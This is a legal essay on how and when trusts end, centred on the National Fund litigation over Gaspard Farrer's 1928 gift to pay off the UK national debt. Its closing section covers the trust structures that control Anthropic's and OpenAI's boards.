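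Returning the property has drawbacks too. Justice Brennan, who also dissented in *Evans v. Abney*, pointed out that Macon had spent about $46,000 buying out other people's interests in Bacon's land. Federal workers had then turned what one witness called a "wilderness" into a park. Bacon's heirs therefore received land that the public had paid to improve. The public also contributes to many charitable gifts through tax relief, including Buck's. If leftover money always went back, a donor's relatives would have a reason to argue that a charity's work was finished, as Jackson's relatives did.

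Some people worry that donors will give less if courts can change their plans. Dale found many statements of this worry but no data. He noted that England had greatly widened this power in 1960 and suggested checking whether giving fell afterwards.

The case for redirecting a charity's property seems stronger when its purpose has become impossible than when it has been achieved. A similar purpose may still provide some of what the donor wanted if the original plan failed, but if the plan succeeded, the court has to find a further aim that the donor may never have had. Even then, another charity is usually a better recipient than distant relatives whom the donor chose not to benefit.

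Donors can reduce the guesswork by stating when the charity's work will be finished and naming another charity to receive what is left. The Code's 21-year limit does not apply to such a clause, because the property still goes to charity.

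## The National Fund: a trust that waited for a target it could not reach

A donor can state exactly when a charity's work ends and still choose an event that never happens. In January 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in the bank Barings, gave almost £500,000 to help pay off Britain's entire national debt of about £7.6 billion. Barings, as trustee, was to invest the money and reinvest the income until the fund could clear the debt, alone or with other money available for the purpose. Barings would then pay everything to the National Debt Commissioners, who use such gifts to reduce the debt.

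The plan made more sense at the time than it does now. Zacaroli (2020), in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, the first of his High Court judgments on the fund, explains that the First World War had raised the national debt from about £0.6 billion and that the government meant to repay it out of budget surpluses. Farrer also hoped others would add to the fund. A friend at the Treasury told Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, that Farrer thought a visibly growing fund would attract more support than news of an immediate repayment. Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935, left it more than £400,000, and a branch of the British Legion, a veterans' organisation, gave £2 19s. But few large gifts followed, and donations stopped in the 1980s.

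Parliament had to change the law to make the plan possible. Under the ordinary rules, a trust could not save up its income indefinitely, and the commissioners might have used *Saunders v Vautier* to demand the money early. An Act of December 1927 removed both problems for trusts of this kind. While the bill was in Parliament, there was talk of limiting the waiting period, perhaps to 100 years. The Lord Chancellor objected that a donor with a sixty-year plan might give nothing if the limit was fifty. The final Act set no limit but let the Treasury refuse a gift within three months of hearing about it.

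The deed allowed the trustees to pay part of the fund towards the debt early if they thought "national exigencies" required it. *The strange story of the £400m charity that could wind up* (Plaut, 2018) reports that they never thought this necessary, so they cannot have used the power even in the Second World War. According to *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*, a summary by the barristers' chambers Serle Court, Barclays took over as trustee after Barings collapsed, and then sold its trust business to Zedra, a professional trust company.

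### How far away was the target?

By October 2021 the fund was worth about £600 million and the debt was £2,277.6 billion, according to Zacaroli (2022), in *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*. The fund was therefore about 0.026% of the debt, up from 0.007% in 1928. It had never exceeded 0.066%, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General applies for £400 million to be released from legal limbo* (2018).

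In October 2021 the debt was about 3,796 times the size of the fund. If the fund had grown two percentage points a year faster than the debt from then on, it would have taken about 410 years to catch up (ln(3,796) ÷ 0.02, assuming continuous compounding).

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it is probably optimistic. Between 1928 and 2021, even with Dalziel's money, the fund's growth rate exceeded the debt's by only about 1.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, the fund would need almost 600 years to catch up.

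The fund would have fallen short even if the debt had not grown. By 2021 it had reached only about 8% of the £7.6 billion owed in 1928. Everyone in the case agreed that Farrer meant the debt as it stood from time to time, not the 1928 sum.

### When is a very small chance no chance at all?

In May 2018 the Attorney General, who is the government's chief legal adviser and represents charity in court, asked the High Court to let the money go towards the national debt. The court could change the fund's purpose only through cy-près, which requires the original purpose to have failed.

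The Attorney General argued that Farrer's purpose was only to reduce the debt, and that the wait was a matter of timing. Zacaroli held instead that the main purpose was to pay off the whole debt, and that letting the fund grow was essential to it. He treated reducing the debt in a national emergency as a separate, lesser purpose.

Two economists, Martin Ellison of Oxford and Jonathan Portes of King's College London, gave evidence on whether the fund could ever succeed. They thought success had been a reasonable prospect in 1928 but agreed that the chance was now "vanishingly small", even though the fund equalled a larger share of the debt than it had then. The chance had fallen because investors could no longer expect returns as high as in 1928, and governments had since abandoned the policy of repaying the debt. The last budget surplus large enough to cover the interest and repay some of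 the debt was in 2001/02.

Zedra argued that "vanishingly small" did not mean impossible, so nobody had proved that the purpose "cannot be carried out", as section 62 of the Charities Act 2011 requires. The judge replied that the economists had chosen their words because nobody can predict the future with complete certainty. He held that the fund had no possibility of success for all practical purposes, which was enough to meet the requirement. He also relied on another ground in section 62, that the purpose was no longer a suitable and effective use of the property. Keeping to Farrer's plan would have meant holding the money indefinitely without benefiting anyone.

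This is a sensible standard, because a trustee can almost always imagine some way a target could be met. If the law required strict impossibility, a trust like this could last for ever. But the case doesn't settle how small the chance has to be, since both experts thought this one was negligible. A target with a 2% chance of success would be harder to judge, and a court might have to rely on the second ground.

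Zedra also argued that the 1927 Act prevented the court from redirecting the fund, because the Act barred any "person" from requiring a transfer except as the deed directed. Zacaroli held that Parliament had meant to protect donors' plans from legal rules that would defeat them, not to stop a court from helping after events had defeated the plan.

### Why Farrer's heirs lost

Farrer remained anonymous for 92 years. His name came out because descendants of his sisters claimed the money back on a resulting trust.

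They first argued that the charitable trust had never begun, since it would start only once the fund was large enough. The judge compared two older cases. In *Chamberlayne v Brockett* (1872), a woman left money to build almshouses once somebody gave land for them. The court held that the money belonged to charity from her death, even though building had to wait. In *Re Lord Stratheden and Campbell* (1894), a man left a yearly sum to a volunteer corps "on the appointment of the next lieutenant-colonel". That gift failed because it depended on an event that might not happen within the time the law allowed.

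Zacaroli thought Farrer's gift was like the almshouses. The deed used words about timing, such as "until" and "then", and named nobody else to receive the money if the target proved unreachable. The trustees also had to consider from the first day whether an emergency justified an early payment, which would have made little sense if the trust did not yet exist.

One group of heirs also argued that the plan had been impossible from the start. If so, the family could claim the money unless Farrer had a wider charitable aim. But the court had to judge the plan's prospects as they stood in 1928. Ellison had run 10,000 projections based on the history known then, assuming that the debt stayed at £7.6 billion, and in every reasonable case the fund eventually cleared it. Nobody in 1928 could have known that another world war would begin in 11 years. The purpose had therefore failed only later, when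 the money already belonged to charity and the family no longer had a claim. The judge added that Farrer did have a wider aim, to benefit the nation.

The heirs suggested that Farrer had really wanted to help Barings by giving it a large, tax-free fund to manage for decades. Farrer had worried about the bank's future, but the judge considered the theory speculative and highly unlikely.

### Should the money reduce the debt or support charities?

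The judge still had to choose a new purpose. In December 2021 he compared two schemes. The Attorney General wanted to change one clause of the deed so that the fund would go to the commissioners almost immediately. Zedra wanted to transfer it to a new company, which could spend the capital, or only the income, on any charitable purposes in the United Kingdom. Sir Stephen Bubb, an expert on charities, suggested giving the money away at once, setting up a grant-making trust, or making grants and loans through existing charities. He and Zedra preferred the last option, but the new company would have decided.

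Section 67 of the Charities Act requires a court to consider three things when it chooses a new purpose:

- the spirit of the original gift
- the desirability of a purpose close to the original one
- the need for purposes that are "suitable and effective" in current social and economic circumstances

In January 2022 Zacaroli chose the Attorney General's scheme. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in November 2023 in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*. Lewison (2023) gave the judgment, and the other two judges agreed.

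**The spirit of the gift.** Zedra said that Farrer had wanted to benefit everyone in the country and encourage generosity. Zacaroli took the narrower view that Farrer had wanted to benefit the nation by trying to free it from debt. Lewison doubted some of Zacaroli's reasons. Zacaroli had thought, for instance, that a gift to the nation was charitable only if it had to reduce the debt, but in *Re Smith* (1932) the Court of Appeal had upheld a gift "unto my country England". Lewison still agreed with the conclusion, because Zedra's version left out the debt, the one thing Farrer had chosen to give money for.

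Reducing the debt is close to paying it off. Zedra objected that it was too close, because it had the same defect as the failed plan. The judges disagreed, because a fund far too small to clear a debt can still reduce it. During the appeal Sir Launcelot Henderson, another of the judges, observed that the Attorney General's scheme turned the deed's secondary purpose into its main one. Zedra's scheme would not have affected the debt.

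Zedra's best point was that the payment would not serve a suitable and effective purpose. Its barrister called the payment "a futile, symbolic gesture". Ellison calculated that it would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to spend another £1.19 on each primary school pupil. In 2021/22 the government expected to borrow £183 billion, so it would borrow the value of the fund again in little more than a day.

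Zacaroli accepted that this factor favoured Zedra, but not by enough to outweigh the other two. He said that any payment, however small, would reduce the national debt by that amount. Lewison thought Zedra would have had a strong argument if effectiveness were considered in the abstract. But Farrer had always intended the fund to end when the trustees paid it over, rather than become a permanent endowment for general charity. The court had to decide which purpose was appropriate for this particular gift, not how best to spend £600 million.

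The decision on effectiveness is the hardest to accept. Section 67 refers to a "need" for effective purposes but only to the "desirability" of purposes close to the original ones, and the experts agreed that the effect on the economy would be negligible. A barristers' newsletter, XXIV Old Buildings' *Private Client Update* (2022), described a potential tension between theory and pragmatism in weighing the factors. But Zedra's scheme was so broad that it had little connection with Farrer's gift. A scheme limited to giving historic sites and works of art to the nation, which Farrer had mentioned in his letter, might have been a stronger rival, but the court had only two schemes to consider.

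### Was Zedra right to appeal?

A trustee who loses a case about how to run a trust should normally accept the decision or appeal at its own expense. Zedra said it would seek permission to appeal only if the fund paid the costs. The Attorney General opposed this and argued that Zedra had a conflict of interest, because it earned fees from the fund and might benefit, at least indirectly, from its own scheme.

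Zacaroli (2023), in *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*, did not need to decide whether the conflict mattered, because he gave no weight to Zedra's opinion that an appeal was worthwhile. He thought the appeal had no real prospect of success and had already refused permission. But he accepted that if the scheme he had ordered produced no practical benefit, charity in general had an interest in correcting it. A senior barrister had also advised that Zedra had a real prospect of winning. Zacaroli therefore let Zedra use the fund's money to ask the Court of Appeal for permission and, if it was granted, to appeal.

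He did limit what Zedra could spend on asking for permission to appeal. Zedra had already spent more than £180,000 on the possible appeal and related applications, and he allowed it only another £25,000. He did not cap spending on the appeal itself. He also accepted that Zedra and its advisers were acting properly.

Zedra had a real conflict of interest, but the Attorney General was not obviously disinterested either. She represented charity and was also a member of the government whose debt the money would reduce. Without Zedra, the court would probably have heard no argument for another use. The appeal also clarified how section 67 works, as Radcliffe Chambers, where Zedra's barristers practise, points out in its note *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General*.

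The fund handed over £585 million in cash and some government bonds in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt's *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (2026). The commissioners used the cash to buy more bonds. The UK Debt Management Office's *Cancellation of Gilt Held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2026) announced that the commissioners would cancel £607.4 million of the bonds on 9 January 2026, 98 years to the day after Farrer's deed.

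### Ninety years without a deadline

In 1939, long before the case began, a Labour MP, Frederick Bellenger, asked whether the fund's deed should be altered, but the government saw no reason to change it. By 2009 the trustee itself recognised that the fund had little prospect of reaching its target, according to Civil Society's *Questions in Commons over £475m charity which spends nothing on cause* (2018). The Charity Commission later referred the matter to the Attorney General. When another MP asked about progress in 2015, the Attorney General promised a proposal "in due course", and he went to court three years later.

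The deed required the trustees to decide when the fund was large enough, but apparently did not require anyone to check at any particular time whether it could ever become so. Charity law filled only part of this gap. Lewison quoted a House of Lords judge who had said in 1948 that trustees must apply for a new purpose if the old one becomes superfluous or illegal, and section 61 of the Charities Act now imposes a similar duty. But that duty arises only once the purpose has failed. A plan that depends on a distant target does not fail on any particular day, so the trustees could reasonably postpone the question each year.

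The trustee also had a financial reason to wait, because since 1986 its fee had been a percentage of the fund's value. In a year when the fund grew to £475 million, the trustee received £355,000 and the investment manager £589,000, according to Civil Society's *£475m charity which spends nothing on cause ‘trying to close’*. Ainsworth, in *The strange story of the National Fund*, suspects that the trustees were in no hurry to lose this income, and that the Charity Commission, facing budget cuts, had little reason to pursue the matter.

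That may help to explain the earlier decades, but it is less convincing after 2009, because the charity had said publicly since then that it wanted to close. In early 2018 Zedra told the journalist Martin Plaut that it was waiting for the Attorney General to go to court (Plaut, 2018, *The British charity that made no charitable donation for 91 years*). It then expected the fund to go towards the debt and the charity to end, and did not propose a scheme under which the fund could continue until later. The government therefore seems more responsible than the trustee for the last years of delay.

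The 100-year limit that Parliament rejected would not have ended the wait sooner, since it would have run until 2028. A duty to review the target every ten or twenty years might have. The trustees would then have had to say, soon after the Second World War greatly increased the debt, whether they still believed the fund could pay it off.

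## Who decides: courts, trustees and people named in the deed

For years, the National Fund's trustee wanted to close the charity but could not do so alone. A trustee's opinion that a trust has served its purpose matters in practice, because the trustee holds the property and can pay it out. But the opinion does not bind people with a claim to the property, who can ask a court to decide.

### Why the trustee's word is not enough

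A trustee who earns fees, as the National Fund's did, has a reason to keep a trust going too long. Other trustees have a reason to end one too soon. If a son is the trustee of a fund that pays income to his mother and will pass to him after her, he gains if the trust ends early.

A wrong answer can also cost the trustee a lot of money. At common law, a trustee who paid the fund to the wrong person had to make good the loss, however careful the trustee had been. Section 1007 of the Uniform Trust Code softens this rule. A trustee who takes reasonable care to find out whether an event has happened, such as a death, a divorce or the completion of a course of study, is not liable for a loss that results from not knowing about it.

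This protects a trustee who keeps paying a student because the student hid his graduation, but probably not one who knows all the facts and wrongly concludes that the trust's purpose has been achieved. Section 1006 might still protect that second trustee, because it covers reasonable reliance on the wording of the deed.

Executors made an expensive mistake of this kind when they misread the will of Caleb Diplock, who had left money for "charitable or benevolent" objects. They paid it to more than a hundred charities before the House of Lords held that the gift was void, because a benevolent object need not be charitable. Diplock's next of kin then brought 120 associated actions to recover the money, according to *Legal Notes* (1948), an account in an actuaries' journal.

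A trustee can reduce the risk by keeping the beneficiaries informed. Under the model Code, a beneficiary who receives a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and states the time limit has one year to sue, or two in Kansas. If the trustee sends no such report, the limit is generally five years after the trust ends or the trustee leaves office.

### Asking the court first

A trustee who is unsure can ask a court for directions before paying anyone, even if nobody is in dispute. American courts have traditionally answered such requests when there is reasonable doubt about what a trustee may or must do, but they do not ordinarily tell a trustee how to use a discretionary power.

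Trustees can also ask an English court to approve what lawyers call a momentous decision, such as selling a family's company or giving away the whole fund. The judge checks that the trustee has the power to do it, has honestly reached a reasonable view and has no conflict of interest that taints the decision. The decision remains the trustee's, but a trustee with a serious conflict can hand it over to the judge.

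In the Scottish case *Davidson's Trustees v Arnott* (1950), trustees asked the court to choose between rival claims to money whose purpose had apparently ended. A Mr Davidson had built a cottage hospital in his native town of Girvan, and after his death his trustees spent about half the income of his estate on it. On 5 July 1948 the hospital passed to the new National Health Service. The trustees argued that the money should go to a similar purpose, while the next of kin argued that it should go to them.

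### Declaring that a trust is over, or choosing to end it

A judge may have to decide whether a trust has already ended, or whether to end it now. To decide whether it has already ended, the judge works out what its purpose was and whether that purpose has been achieved. If so, the trust ended automatically under section 410(a) of the Code, perhaps years before the hearing, and the judge can only declare that it ended. To end a trust that is still running, the judge needs a power to change people's rights, such as one of the powers in sections 411 to 414.

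Whether a judge declares that a trust has already ended or ends it now can affect who gets the money. Suppose a trust of $500,000 pays Leo the income, $20,000 a year, until he completes his education, and then gives the capital to his cousin Nora. Leo graduates in 2023 but keeps taking evening classes, and the trustee keeps paying him until 2026. If a judge declares that Leo completed his education in 2023, Nora can argue that the $60,000 paid since then was hers. If the judge thinks the evening classes counted but ends the trust in 2026 because of something the settlor did not foresee, Leo keeps the $60,000.

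English judges have a wide power to make declarations, but they can change a private trust only in limited circumstances. In *Chapman v Chapman*, the House of Lords refused to rearrange a family's trusts to save tax. Lord Simonds said that it was "not the function of the court to alter a trust" just because the change would benefit a child.

Judges sometimes have to decide, in one case, both whether a trust's purpose still stands and what should happen to the trust. In the National Fund litigation, Zacaroli had to find that Farrer's purpose had failed before he could choose a new one. Under section 411 of the Code, if the beneficiaries ask to end a trust without the settlor's consent, the court must first decide whether a material purpose requires the trust to continue.

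### Who can bring the case?

Section 410(b) of the Code lets a trustee or beneficiary ask a court to approve or disapprove a proposal to end a trust under the later sections, even if ending it does not require the court's permission. For example, a beneficiary can challenge a trustee who winds up a small trust and divides the money badly.

This list leaves a gap for trusts that have ended automatically. Section 201 helps to fill it by letting any "interested person" bring a question about a trust's administration to court. The table shows who can usually start a case about whether a trust should end or has ended.

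| Kind of trust | Uniform Trust Code | England |
|---|---|---|
| Private trust | The trustee or a beneficiary; the settlor as well, if the proposed ending is by consent | The trustee or a beneficiary |
| Charitable trust | The trustee, the attorney general or a charity that the deed requires the trustee to pay; the settlor can also ask for cy-près | The Attorney General; the Charity Commission, with the Attorney General's agreement; or the charity, its trustees or another interested person, usually with the Commission's permission |
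| Purpose trust | The trustee and probably the enforcer | Seldom relevant, because English law allows few such trusts |

Under the Code, a charity that the trustee may support but does not have to has no special right to sue. In Kansas, the attorney general can start a case when a charitable purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impractical, and has a right to be heard if someone else starts it.

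In England the Charity Commission can often change a charity's purposes without a court. It normally waits for the trustees to ask. If they unreasonably refuse to ask, it can change the purposes anyway, but only if the charity is at least 40 years old.

Purpose trusts have the weakest protection. The official comment mentions only an enforcer's rights to receive notices and give consents, so an enforcer may not be able to start every kind of case. If the trust is for an animal, anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The Code has no such provision for other purpose trusts. If the trustee and the enforcer are both content to continue the trust, nobody else may be able to object.

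A court can also act on its own initiative. But under the Code, American courts do not routinely supervise trusts, so a judge is unlikely to learn that a trust's purpose has been achieved or become impossible unless someone brings a case.

### Can the deed name someone else to judge?

A settlor who does not want a court to decide can include a clause in the deed that leaves the decision to the trustees or an outsider. Most English cases on such clauses concern who may benefit from a trust, but the reasoning should also apply to a clause about when a trust has achieved its purpose.

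English judges distinguish between conceptual and evidential uncertainty. A term is conceptually uncertain if its words are too vague for anyone to know which facts would satisfy it, and evidentially uncertain if the words are clear but the facts are hard to establish. If a trust lasts "until malaria has killed nobody in Kenya for three years", showing that it has ended may take a lot of evidence. A trust that lasts "until Kenya is healthy" has a worse problem, because people could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether the trust had ended.

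In *Re Coxen* (1948), a widow could live in her late husband's house until, in the trustees' opinion, she had permanently stopped living there. Mr Justice Jenkins let the trustees decide this because the event was clear enough for them to recognise. He added that a settlor could not save a vague condition "merely by making [the trustees'] opinion the criterion" (quoted in Wilde (2020), *Can arbiters resolve conceptual uncertainty regarding trust beneficiaries?*). In *Re Jones* (1953), a woman would lose her income if the trustee company thought she had a "social or other relationship" with a particular person. The judge followed Jenkins and held the condition void.

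Courts are stricter about a condition that takes a benefit away than about one a person must meet to receive it. This matters for a clause that ends a trust, because someone will often lose an income or a home.

The best-known case about an outside expert is the Court of Appeal's *Re Tuck's Settlement* (1977). Sir Adolph Tuck became a baronet in 1910 and wanted his successors to be Jewish. In 1912 he put money in trust for each later baronet who was of the Jewish faith and married to an "approved wife", meaning a woman of Jewish blood who had been brought up in the faith and still practised it. If there was any doubt about a wife, the decision of either of two Chief Rabbis in London would be "conclusive".

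Sir Adolph's grandson, Sir Bruce, divorced his first wife, who had met the test, and in 1968 married a woman who did not. It was then argued that "Jewish blood" was too vague and that the whole trust failed, which would return the money to Sir Adolph's estate.

All three judges upheld the trust, but for different reasons. Lord Denning thought the Chief Rabbi's clause resolved any vagueness. People who make a contract can agree to accept an expert's decision, and he saw no reason why a settlor could not do the same. Lord Justice Eveleigh thought Sir Adolph had adopted the Chief Rabbi's own definition of the Jewish faith, so there was no vagueness to resolve. Lord Russell read "Jewish blood" to mean some Jewish blood, which was clear enough for a court to apply, and did not rule on the clause.

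So only Denning clearly accepted that an expert can save a phrase too vague for a judge. Wilde agrees with Denning, and would let a settlor appoint anyone to decide, including the trustees. He says people can be expert in different ways. A rabbi understands the concept of Jewishness, while a widow may have no special understanding of friendship but know exactly who her husband's friends were. A settlor might need either kind of expert to decide when a purpose is achieved, such as a doctor to confirm that a disease has gone, or an old colleague who knows what the settlor hoped to accomplish.

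Wilde concedes that the courts may not accept such a simple rule. It is safer for the deed to use words a court could apply and to appoint someone to apply them. That person may die or refuse to act, so the deed should also name a substitute.

The House of Lords considered how wrong trustees' decisions can be and still stand in *Dundee General Hospital Board of Management v Bell's Trustees* (1952), often called *Dundee General Hospitals v Walker*. A man had left money to a hospital in Dundee, provided that the state had not taken over the hospital by the time he died. He gave his trustees "sole and absolute discretion" to decide whether it had. Legislation to nationalise hospitals was already under way, and part of it applied retrospectively. The trustees decided that the hospital did not qualify for the money.

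The judges let the trustees' decision stand without asking whether they would have reached it themselves. Lord Normand thought it was not "extravagantly unreasonable" for the trustees to take the retrospective provisions into account, or to doubt whether the hospital had been wholly free of state control. A court could have set the decision aside if the trustees had misread the will, because they would then have answered the wrong question.

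**Shutting out the court.** In *Re Wynn (deceased)*, also decided in 1952, a will made the trustees' decision final on any matter in dispute between them and the beneficiaries. Mr Justice Danckwerts held the clause void because it tried to take away the right to sue. A similar argument had come before the Chancery Division in *Re Raven* (1915), where a national charity and its Leicester branch both claimed a legacy and the trustees wanted to choose between them. The branch's treasurer was happy for them to do so, perhaps because the dead man had subscribed to the branch and not to the national body. The national charity insisted that a judge decide, so the trustees had to go to court.

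These cases are not entirely consistent, and Denning thought the older ones needed reconsidering after *Dundee*. But a settlor can probably let a named person decide a defined question and expect a court to respect an honest and reasonable answer. No wording will stop a court from checking that the person acted honestly, understood the deed and reached a decision that a reasonable person could reach.

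### Ending a trust without a judge

The people involved often settle matters by agreement, which section 111 of the Uniform Trust Code makes binding. They can agree on what the deed means, for example. The agreement must respect the trust's material purposes and have terms that a court could properly have approved. According to the official comment, they cannot use such an agreement to end a trust in a way the law does not otherwise allow.

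The power to agree on what the deed means could still be important. Leo, Nora and the trustee might agree that "education" meant a first degree. If that is right, the trust ended when Leo graduated, and nobody has to ask a judge to end it. Such an agreement seems proper if the deed is ambiguous, but it would evade the rules if everyone knew that the settlor had meant to include evening classes. Any of them can ask a court to check the agreement.

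Other statutes on settlements overlap with section 111, and some do not protect a trust's material purpose. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes a 2017 North Dakota case about whether a settlor had the mental capacity to create a trust. The court applied the state's rules on court-approved compromises instead of section 111, so the trust's material purpose did not limit the settlement.

A deed can also appoint a trust protector, a person other than the trustee who has some power over the trust. Protectors commonly have power to replace the trustee or veto certain payments, and some can change the terms or end the trust. A protector can act much faster than a court and may know the settlor's aims well. But protectors can have conflicts of interest too, and a friend chosen by the settlor may die long before the trust ends.

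In many American states, a trustee who has discretion to pay out capital can also move it into a new trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. In 1992, New York passed the first statute allowing it. Decanting leaves the original trust empty, so the trustee has in effect ended it without proving that its purpose was achieved or impossible. The statutes generally require the trustee to respect the duties owed under the original trust, and many require notice to the beneficiaries.

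### A trust that its trustee thought nobody needed

A trustee in Bermuda used powers in a deed to empty a family's trust because it thought the reason for the trust no longer existed. The dispute reached the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some British territories and Commonwealth countries.

According to the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), two brothers, YC and YT Wang, had built Formosa Plastics into one of the largest businesses in Taiwan. In May 2001 they arranged for two trusts to be set up on the same day. The smaller, the Global Resource Trust, held company shares worth about US$90 million for their children and later descendants. The larger, the Wang Family Trust, held shares worth about US$567 million for purposes such as supporting the business and helping people in need. Despite its name, no member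 of the family could benefit from it.

The Global Resource Trust was meant partly to give the children a stake in the company's success. By 2005 the brothers had decided to keep large shareholdings, which the children would eventually inherit. They told the people running the trust that the children no longer needed it, and the directors of the trustee company agreed. The trust deed allowed the trustee to add or exclude "any person" as a possible beneficiary. In September 2005 the trustee excluded every family member, added the Wang Family Trust and transferred the whole fund to it.

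The two trustee companies had the same five directors, four of whom were the brothers' children. The four had therefore given up their own chance of benefiting from the smaller trust, but would still help control the money as directors of the larger trust's trustee. The Privy Council called the transfer a "momentous decision" and noted that the trustee had not asked a court to approve it.

Some family members challenged the transfer. A judge in Bermuda held it void, the Bermuda Court of Appeal upheld the transfer, and in 2022 the Privy Council held it void again. Lord Richards accepted that the wording of the power was wide enough to cover what the trustee had done. But a trustee may use a power only for the purpose the settlor gave it for. The deed was plainly for the benefit of the family, and the brothers had set up a separate trust for their other aims. The power was meant to help the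 family, for instance by adding a beneficiary's wife or stepchild, but the trustee had used it to leave the whole family with nothing.

The brothers were still alive in 2005 and supported the transfer, but their support did not make it valid. The trustee could take account of their later wishes when using its powers, but those wishes could not change the purpose the powers had in 2001. Lord Richards also found nothing in the deed to suggest that the family's interests would end if the trustee decided that the children no longer needed the incentive.

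The Privy Council rejected the family's argument that no trustee may ever use such a power to destroy the basis of a trust. It said that whether a trustee may do so depends on the deed and the circumstances in which the settlor made it. The brothers could therefore probably have given the trustee a power to end the trust once the children had enough shares of their own. A trustee should not assume that broad wording in a deed gives it such a power.

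Miller and Turner (2023) report in *Exercise regime* that the litigation began in 2018, 13 years after the transfer. By then the brothers were dead, and the shares were worth several times their 2001 value.

### The March of Dimes after polio

The March of Dimes, an American charity, decided for itself what to do once it had largely succeeded. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It paid for the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, the results of a huge 1954 trial showed that the vaccine was safe and effective. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1958. That year the foundation's leaders announced that they would turn to birth defects, along with arthritis and virus research.

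The foundation was a corporation, and the board of a charitable corporation can usually widen its purposes for money it raises in future. So no court had to find that the work on polio was finished, and no one had to show that birth defects were the closest alternative. Money already given for a stated purpose generally remains tied to that purpose.

The decision to continue the foundation kept together a large network of volunteers and people with experience of funding medical research. But the people who made that decision also ran the foundation, so they had an obvious reason to prefer taking on a new disease to closing.

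They did face one test that the trustee of an endowment does not, because the foundation depended on new donations and anyone who disliked its new purpose could stop giving. The National Fund could continue for decades after donations stopped because it had income from its investments. Letting an organisation judge its own success therefore seems much less dangerous if it has to keep persuading people to fund it.

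### Are courts good judges of success?

A judge does not lose a fee or gain a share of the fund when a trust ends. The people affected can present evidence and question each other's witnesses, as in the case where economists gave evidence on the national debt. The judge also has to give reasons, which makes mistakes easier to find. In *Grand View*, the Privy Council could examine the Bermuda courts' reasoning step by step, but the family learned little of the trustee's reasoning until there was a lawsuit.

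Courts are expensive, though, and the trust often pays. In *Re Tuck*, the fund paid everyone's costs except the losing side's. The Uniform Trust Code lets a judge charge costs to the trust or to one of the parties, as fairness requires. The $12 million of legal fees in the Buck litigation left a fund of more than $400 million largely intact, but even a short hearing could use up much of a $50,000 trust.

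Judges may also know less about the subject than the person a settlor would choose. Denning thought that a Chief Rabbi could decide who was Jewish better than any court, and that the family would accept his answer more readily. A court can hear expert witnesses, but that adds cost.

The most serious weakness is that courts depend on someone to bring a case. This is a small problem when a beneficiary is waiting for the money, but a much larger one when a charity's trustee is content to carry on and its regulator is busy, or when a purpose trust has a passive enforcer.

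For most trusts, a court is therefore probably more useful for reviewing decisions than for making them first. A settlor could name an independent expert to decide whether a clearly described event has happened, and require a decision with reasons every few years. Anyone with an interest in the trust could then challenge a decision in court. The regular deadline would prevent the kind of drift that kept the National Fund going. The settlor would still have to ensure that somebody receives the decisions and has the right and the money to contest them.

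## How the bodies that control Anthropic and OpenAI can be ended

A purpose trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a charity controls OpenAI. Neither has beneficiaries who could claim its property as Daniel Vautier claimed his stock. Other people can change or end these bodies, though not the same people in each case.

### Why judges distrusted trusts without beneficiaries

English judges refused to uphold most trusts for non-charitable purposes. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, decided in 1804 and upheld the next year, a woman had left the residue of her estate to the bishop for "objects of benevolence and liberality". Those words covered more than charity, and no particular person could complain if the bishop did nothing. Sir William Grant held that a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can enforce it, so the money went to the woman's next of kin.

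*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) is closer to the situation of an AI company, because the trust held shares in a business. Lord Astor had put nearly all the shares of the company that owned *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, in trust for aims that included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and the aims were too vague for a court to supervise. Judges also worried that a trust for a purpose, unlike one for a person, could tie up property for ever.

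Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code addresses the objections about enforcement and duration by providing for an enforcer and limiting enforcement to 21 years, so nobody could enforce a 2023 trust after 2044. It does much less about vagueness, since it lets a settlor leave the choice of purpose to the trustee.

Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic's trust, has not enacted the Code. Section 3556 of its trust statute upholds a trust that has a declared purpose but no identifiable beneficiary, as long as the purpose can be attained. Delaware also allows a trust that holds shares to last forever.

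John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, wrote in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. If the trustees began choosing directors in return for favours, the company could sue them. The right to enforce the trust does not include a right to end it or to overrule an honest choice of director. People outside the company cannot enforce the trust, though the trustees are supposed to consider their interests.

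The designers of Anthropic's trust set it up as a noncharitable purpose trust because its trustees must weigh the financial interests of stockholders as well as "the long-term benefit of humanity." Benefiting humanity sounds like a charitable purpose, which an attorney general could enforce, but a charitable trust has to serve charity alone.

If the purpose is achieved or fails, the outcome depends first on the trust agreement. Section 410(a) of the Code does not apply in Delaware, but the older common-law rule is similar. Under that rule, the trust ends, and any property the agreement does not dispose of goes back on a resulting trust.

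That rule would work badly for a share whose only value is its vote. Anthropic created the share for the trust, so the share would presumably go back to Anthropic. But a Delaware company cannot vote its own shares, so unless Anthropic's charter provided for this, nobody could elect the directors whom the trust now elects.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement. The founders hold a majority of the vote that elects the other three.

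| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
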